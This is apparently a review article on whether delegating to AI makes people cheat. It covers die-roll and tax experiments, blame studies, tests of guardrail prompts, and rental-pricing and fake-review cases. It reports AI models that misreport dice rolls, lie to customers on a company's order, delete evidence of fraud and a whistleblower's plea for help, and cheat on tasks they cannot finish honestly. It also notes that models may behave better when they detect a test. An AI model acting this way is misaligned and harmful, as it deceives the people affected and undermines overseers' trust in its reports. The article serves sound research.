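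It is also unclear how people would use a dial if more than 25 cents were at stake, or if someone else stood to lose. The tax task, in which cheating took money from a charity, used only written instructions. The dial was used in the die-roll task, where cheating cost only the researchers, so the paper's most striking figure comes from a game without an obvious victim. One of the paper's real-world examples is rental pricing software over which the US Justice Department brought a price-fixing case. A landlord using such software can gain far more than a participant did, but could harm tenants and may face legal risk.

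Cheating in the die-roll task predicts some real misconduct, including fare-dodging on public transport. But that evidence comes from people who reported their own rolls. It doesn't show that people who cheat through an AI by setting a dial in an experiment would also cheat through a pricing algorithm.

### Do people use machines to escape blame?

An experiment by Feier and colleagues suggested that delegating to a machine shields people from blame better than delegating to a person does. In it, 149 participants solved logic puzzles, and each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was either a human or a machine programmed to make mistakes as often as the humans did. That other participant could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's earnings or take up to €4 away.

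After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received about €0.44 more than people who had relied on their own answers. Delegating to a human brought no detectable advantage. Feier and colleagues tested each advantage separately, which is weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the two directly. Participants delegated to the machine 56% of the time and to the human 46% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant, so they did not clearly exploit the machine's advantage. Nobody in the experiment cheated, so it shows that delegating to a machine may reduce blame for an honest mistake, but not whether it also reduces blame for a lie.

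A larger study did find that people were more willing to delegate to a machine than to a human. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 people in two experiments to choose between paying for a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven, or to let a delegate choose. In the larger experiment, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a human. When a real donation was at stake, people delegated to the AI more often and to the human less often than when the choice was hypothetical.

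Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that AI is good at moral decisions so that they can hand over responsibility. People who could delegate to an AI did rate its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real, which supports this view. But when participants in the first experiment explained why they had delegated to AI, 44% said it would decide better and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. The study suggests that people may welcome AI when a choice is hard. It doesn't test whether they use AI to escape blame for wrongdoing, because participants could not profit from the decision and neither option was wrong.

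### When delegation made people more cooperative

People can also behave better when they delegate. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using a game in which six players tried to avoid a shared loss. Each player started with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. If not, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it.

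Of 12 groups of people playing for themselves, 8 reached the target. So did 13 of 15 groups whose members each chose one of five ready-made artificial agents to play for them, and 7 of 8 groups whose members programmed their own agents. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the delegating groups about one time in six, even if delegation made no difference. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because the groups playing for themselves came from an earlier experiment.

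Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, sticking to the plan when its owner might be tempted to contribute less or might retaliate against a player who had contributed too little. The die-roll task involves no such plan and nobody to retaliate against.

The incentives also differ. A selfish agent in the shared-loss game could cost its owner everything, while a dishonest agent in the die-roll task earned more. People in both settings could choose agents by how they behaved, and they tended to choose cooperative agents in the shared-loss game and dishonest ones in the die-roll task. They may have been choosing, at least partly, whichever agents seemed likely to leave them with more money.

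Deciding in advance may also matter. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier work by de Melo and others in which people treated others more fairly when they acted through a machine, and also when they had no machine but stated beforehand what they would do in each situation. A similar test in the die-roll task, with people writing if–then rules for their own reports, would help explain why even explicit rules led to more cheating than reporting in person.

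## Do AI agents obey dishonest orders, and what limits the harm?

A dishonest order does no harm if the agent refuses it. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions from studies 3 and 4 of their 2025 paper to human and machine agents and recorded what each reported. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

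### The same orders for people and machines

The human agents were 975 Americans in the die-roll task and 869 in the tax task. In the die-roll task, each agent read four instructions and reported ten rolls for each. The researchers picked one of the four at random and paid the agent 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an agent who reported honestly when asked for all sixes would earn 10 cents instead of 50.

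The first machine agent was a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports the exact share of requests to cheat fully that each kind of agent carried out.

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain why humans disobeyed dishonest ones. Both complied less with dishonest instructions in the tax task, where cheating fully meant declaring no income and depriving the Red Cross of the 35% tax.

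To check whether subtle differences between the human and machine instructions explained the gap, the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, without saying whom they were written for. GPT-4 still obeyed full-cheating instructions written for people, and many people still refused those written for machines.

Köbis and colleagues think people complied less often than machines because people, unlike machines, feel moral discomfort about being dishonest. But the people in the study also had little to lose by refusing, since they were working for strangers and risked at most 40 cents. An employee who refuses to give a boss false figures may lose their job, so human compliance at work could be well above 42%.

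### Which guardrails worked?

In January 2025 the team tested four models on the 55 requests for full cheating that principals had written for machines in the die-roll task. With no guardrail, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%.

The researchers then added one of three messages. A general one reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. A task-specific one said that inaccurately reporting the die roll is a form of dishonesty. A prohibitive one told the model it was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or at the end of the user's text.

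GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly refused to cheat under all six combinations. The other three mostly kept cheating under five of them and became mostly honest only when the prohibition came after the user's text. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised the newer models more strongly to please users.

Guardrails worked better in the tax task. All three messages led to mostly honest reports when placed after the user's text, except with Llama. The task-specific message had no detectable effect when placed in the system prompt.

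The researchers do not find this encouraging. The best guardrail requires someone to foresee each kind of cheating and add a prohibition against it to every user's message, and a user who wants to cheat won't do so voluntarily. A general sentence in the system prompt would be far easier to deploy, but it had little effect on three of the four models. This is hardest to solve for a general-purpose assistant, whereas a company selling tax software knows what its customers might lie about and could add the prohibition automatically.

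### Do newer models refuse?

All four of those models are now out of date. In tests from 2026, some newer models refused almost every dishonest order, while others obeyed most of them. These tests used different tasks, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026), the broadest study, tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answered a neutral question to confirm that it knew the customer was owed something, such as a refund. In one version, the company then told it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. In another, the company gave it a business reason to deny the claim but never told it to lie. The simulated customers started with low, medium or high trust in the agent, and the ranges below cover all three levels.

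| Model | Lied when told to | Lied with only a business incentive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12–24% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36–38% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83–86% | 22–26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–88% | 36–39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86–87% | 52–54% |
| Llama 3.3 | 91–92% | 22–33% |

When the company ordered the lie, the 18 models lied about 69% of the time on average, and 13 of them lied more than 80% of the time. The order came with a deceptive role and worked examples, so it put more pressure on the models than a bare instruction would. With only an incentive, they lied about 24% of the time on average. A manager who only states a business goal may therefore get lies from some models without asking for any, and so keep plausible deniability.

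Models may also refuse serious crimes more readily than petty ones. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes tests run in January 2026 in which a fictional chief executive told an AI agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and an injured whistleblower's plea for help. The agent had standing orders to obey the executive and protect profits. Sixteen models faced the scenario ten times each, and they deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. GPT-4.1 did so every time and Gemini 3 Pro nine times. Four models never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the victim in all ten runs.

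Another of the four was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. A model's refusal to hide a violent crime is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to inflate an expense claim. Rivasseau also notes that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could make them look better behaved than they are in ordinary use.

Newer evidence on standing instructions is mixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how well agents followed company rules when employees pressed them to break one. Appeals to urgency pushed every model's rule-following towards zero when it had no explicit instruction to resist. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, when given such an instruction, followed the rules at least 96% of the time under eight kinds of pressure, but only 45% to 63% of the time when the employee pleaded urgency.

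Asking models what they would do is a poor substitute for such tests. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that models favoured the honest option in about 80% of moral dilemmas, and more often if they reasoned first. But in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 tasks that it could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of its 120. Nobody had told the models to cheat, so these results don't show how either responds to dishonest orders.

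The 2026 results show that obedience to dishonest orders differs widely between models of the same year, which suggests that it depends a lot on developers' choices. A user whose request one model refuses can therefore often find another that will carry it out.

### How much dishonesty could delegation add?

Köbis and colleagues argue that machine delegation could increase dishonesty even if people ask machines for no more cheating than they ask of humans. People may delegate more often when an agent is cheap and always available, and the agent may be more obedient. The argument amounts to a product:

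*dishonest acts = tasks delegated × share of requests that are dishonest × compliance*

In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 instructions to machines (14.1%) asked for full cheating. At that rate, 1,000 delegated tasks would include about 141 such requests. GPT-4, which complied with 93% of them, would carry out 131. Human agents, who complied with 42%, would carry out 59 if they received the same share of dishonest requests. If cheap AI also doubled the number of delegated tasks, GPT-4's total would rise to 262, more than four times the human total. In the tax task, 76 of the 695 instructions asked for full cheating, which gives 67 dishonest acts per 1,000 tasks for GPT-4 and 28 for humans.

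These totals leave out partial cheating, but GPT-4's total of 131 is still well above the rate in study 1 among people who reported their own rolls. About 50 in 1,000 of those people cheated fully or partly.

The number of delegated tasks is the hardest factor to estimate. In both studies, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves next time. That is a stated preference about a short task with little money at stake, and people may feel differently about delegating a tax return. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, write that there is "insufficient evidence to determine how widespread this behaviour is". They use "delegation" to mean acting on AI advice with little checking, so their conclusion applies only indirectly to handing over a task.

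People's reluctance to delegate may also limit harm less than the 74% figure suggests, because it was strongest among those who had behaved honestly. If 300 honest principals withdrew from the example above, the number of tasks would fall from 1,000 to 700, but GPT-4 would still carry out 131 dishonest requests. The dishonest share of tasks would rise from 14% to 20%.

Compliance also depends on the other factors. If every model refused as reliably as GPT-5.5 did in the customer-service test, the product of the factors would be close to zero however many people asked. But when principals in Köbis and colleagues' supplementary study could choose their agents, they preferred those with a dishonest record. The relevant compliance rate is therefore that of the models dishonest people pick, which is probably higher than the average.

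The product also leaves out the chance of getting caught. The 2021 paper warned that automated wrongdoing leaves little trace of whoever started it, whereas the 2025 paper says that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The amount of evidence may depend on the interface. A saved chat in which someone asks an AI to lie is far stronger evidence of intent than a dial set to "maximize profit".

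### Cases outside the laboratory

Köbis and colleagues open the 2025 paper with three commercial examples. None measures whether users became less honest, and two now look different from the paper's description.

The first concerns ride-hailing algorithms that, according to the paper, urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. The paper mentions no legal finding. Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, reports research in which the drivers did the manipulating, arranging to log off together so that the apparent shortage would raise fares. They were deceiving software that managed them, which is closer to cheating an AI boss than to using an AI delegate.

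The rental pricing case is more relevant. Köbis and colleagues write that an algorithm "engaged in unlawful price fixing", but the US Justice Department's case against its maker, RealPage, ended in a settlement. Prosecutors said the software let landlords compete less and raise rents. ProPublica reported that, under the settlement, RealPage will stop offering software that uses competitively sensitive data shared among landlords. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The Charlotte station WSOC-TV reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

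Some landlords have also faced legal action. Greystar, one of the largest in the country, paid $7 million to settle with several states and agreed not to set rents with RealPage. Mealey's reported in *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) that a judge had entered a consent judgment against another landlord, LivCor.

Landlords who let shared software set their rents can say they never agreed on prices with anyone, which is the kind of deniability the 2021 paper described. But the case would show that the software corrupted them only if they would have refused to coordinate prices directly, and a settlement can't establish that.

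The third example is Rytr, a writing tool that could turn a few generic words into a detailed product review. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In December 2024, the FTC banned Rytr from offering the service. It cancelled the ban a year later, after the Nature paper had appeared, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

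Politics played a part in the reversal, which followed a White House instruction to review orders that burden AI innovation. The agency's new chairman had also voted against the original order. But the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also notes that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had created and used a false review with the tool. Mass-produced reviews are suspicious, but the case doesn't establish that Rytr's users deceived anyone, let alone that they would have been honest without the tool.

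### Changing how people delegate

Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. Their experiments support this advice, since far more people were honest with if–then rules than with the dial. But people use AI partly to avoid spelling everything out, so an assistant that required a rule for every case would be much less useful. Plain labels are a less demanding option, and in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment they reduced cheating with the dial but did not end it.

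Another proposal is to always let people do the task themselves, or to make that the default. In study 1, where people had to use the dial, about 85% cheated. In study 2, where they could choose, about half used the dial and about 85% of those cheated, which is roughly 42% of everyone offered the choice. The option therefore seems to halve cheating, though the reduction is smaller if some of the people who did the task themselves also cheated. It would help less at work, where an employer may require staff to use the AI.

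### Could an AI that refuses undermine itself?

Refusal by the AI has the advantage of not relying on the principal's conscience, and the best 2026 results show it is technically feasible. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, a theoretical paper by Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu from November 2026, raises a long-term objection. In their model, an AI that refuses to act badly first makes people more cooperative and then leaves fewer people wanting one.

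The model uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the paper's illustration, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, so they prefer to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. Neither player can see which type the other is.

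Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. Below that share, the risk of meeting a selfish player is too high, so everyone defects and earns a payoff of 1. Now suppose people can act through either a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or an unconstrained AI, and each player can see which the other chose. Choosing the moral AI is then a credible promise to cooperate, and a conditional cooperator who sees it will cooperate in return.

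If 40% of a population are conditional cooperators, the model's formulas imply that 70% of those cooperators adopt the moral AI, and some cooperation begins. Conditional cooperators' average earnings rise from 1 to 1.31. But selfish people keep the unconstrained AI, exploit anyone whose AI can't defect, and earn 2.12.

Under the model's assumptions, types that earn more become more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches one in six. At that point nobody finds the moral AI worth using, and everyone defects again. The technology leaves the population with fewer cooperative people than it had at the start, although no individual in the model becomes less moral.

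The result is derived mathematically, without data, and covers only some of the cases in which an AI might refuse. In the tax task, an AI that won't lie only denies its user an illicit gain and doesn't expose the user to exploitation by another player. The model fits competition better, such as that between an honest firm and a rival whose AI cheats.

Even there, the outcome changes if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. Both types may then adopt the moral AI, because selfish people would otherwise lose their trading partners. In that case everyone earns 3 and the cooperative share stops falling. The right to refuse does not guarantee this result, because other outcomes that favour the selfish remain possible. Within the model, a law that took unconstrained AI off the market would be more reliable, because nobody could then defect, but it would have to cover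 every AI that people could switch to.
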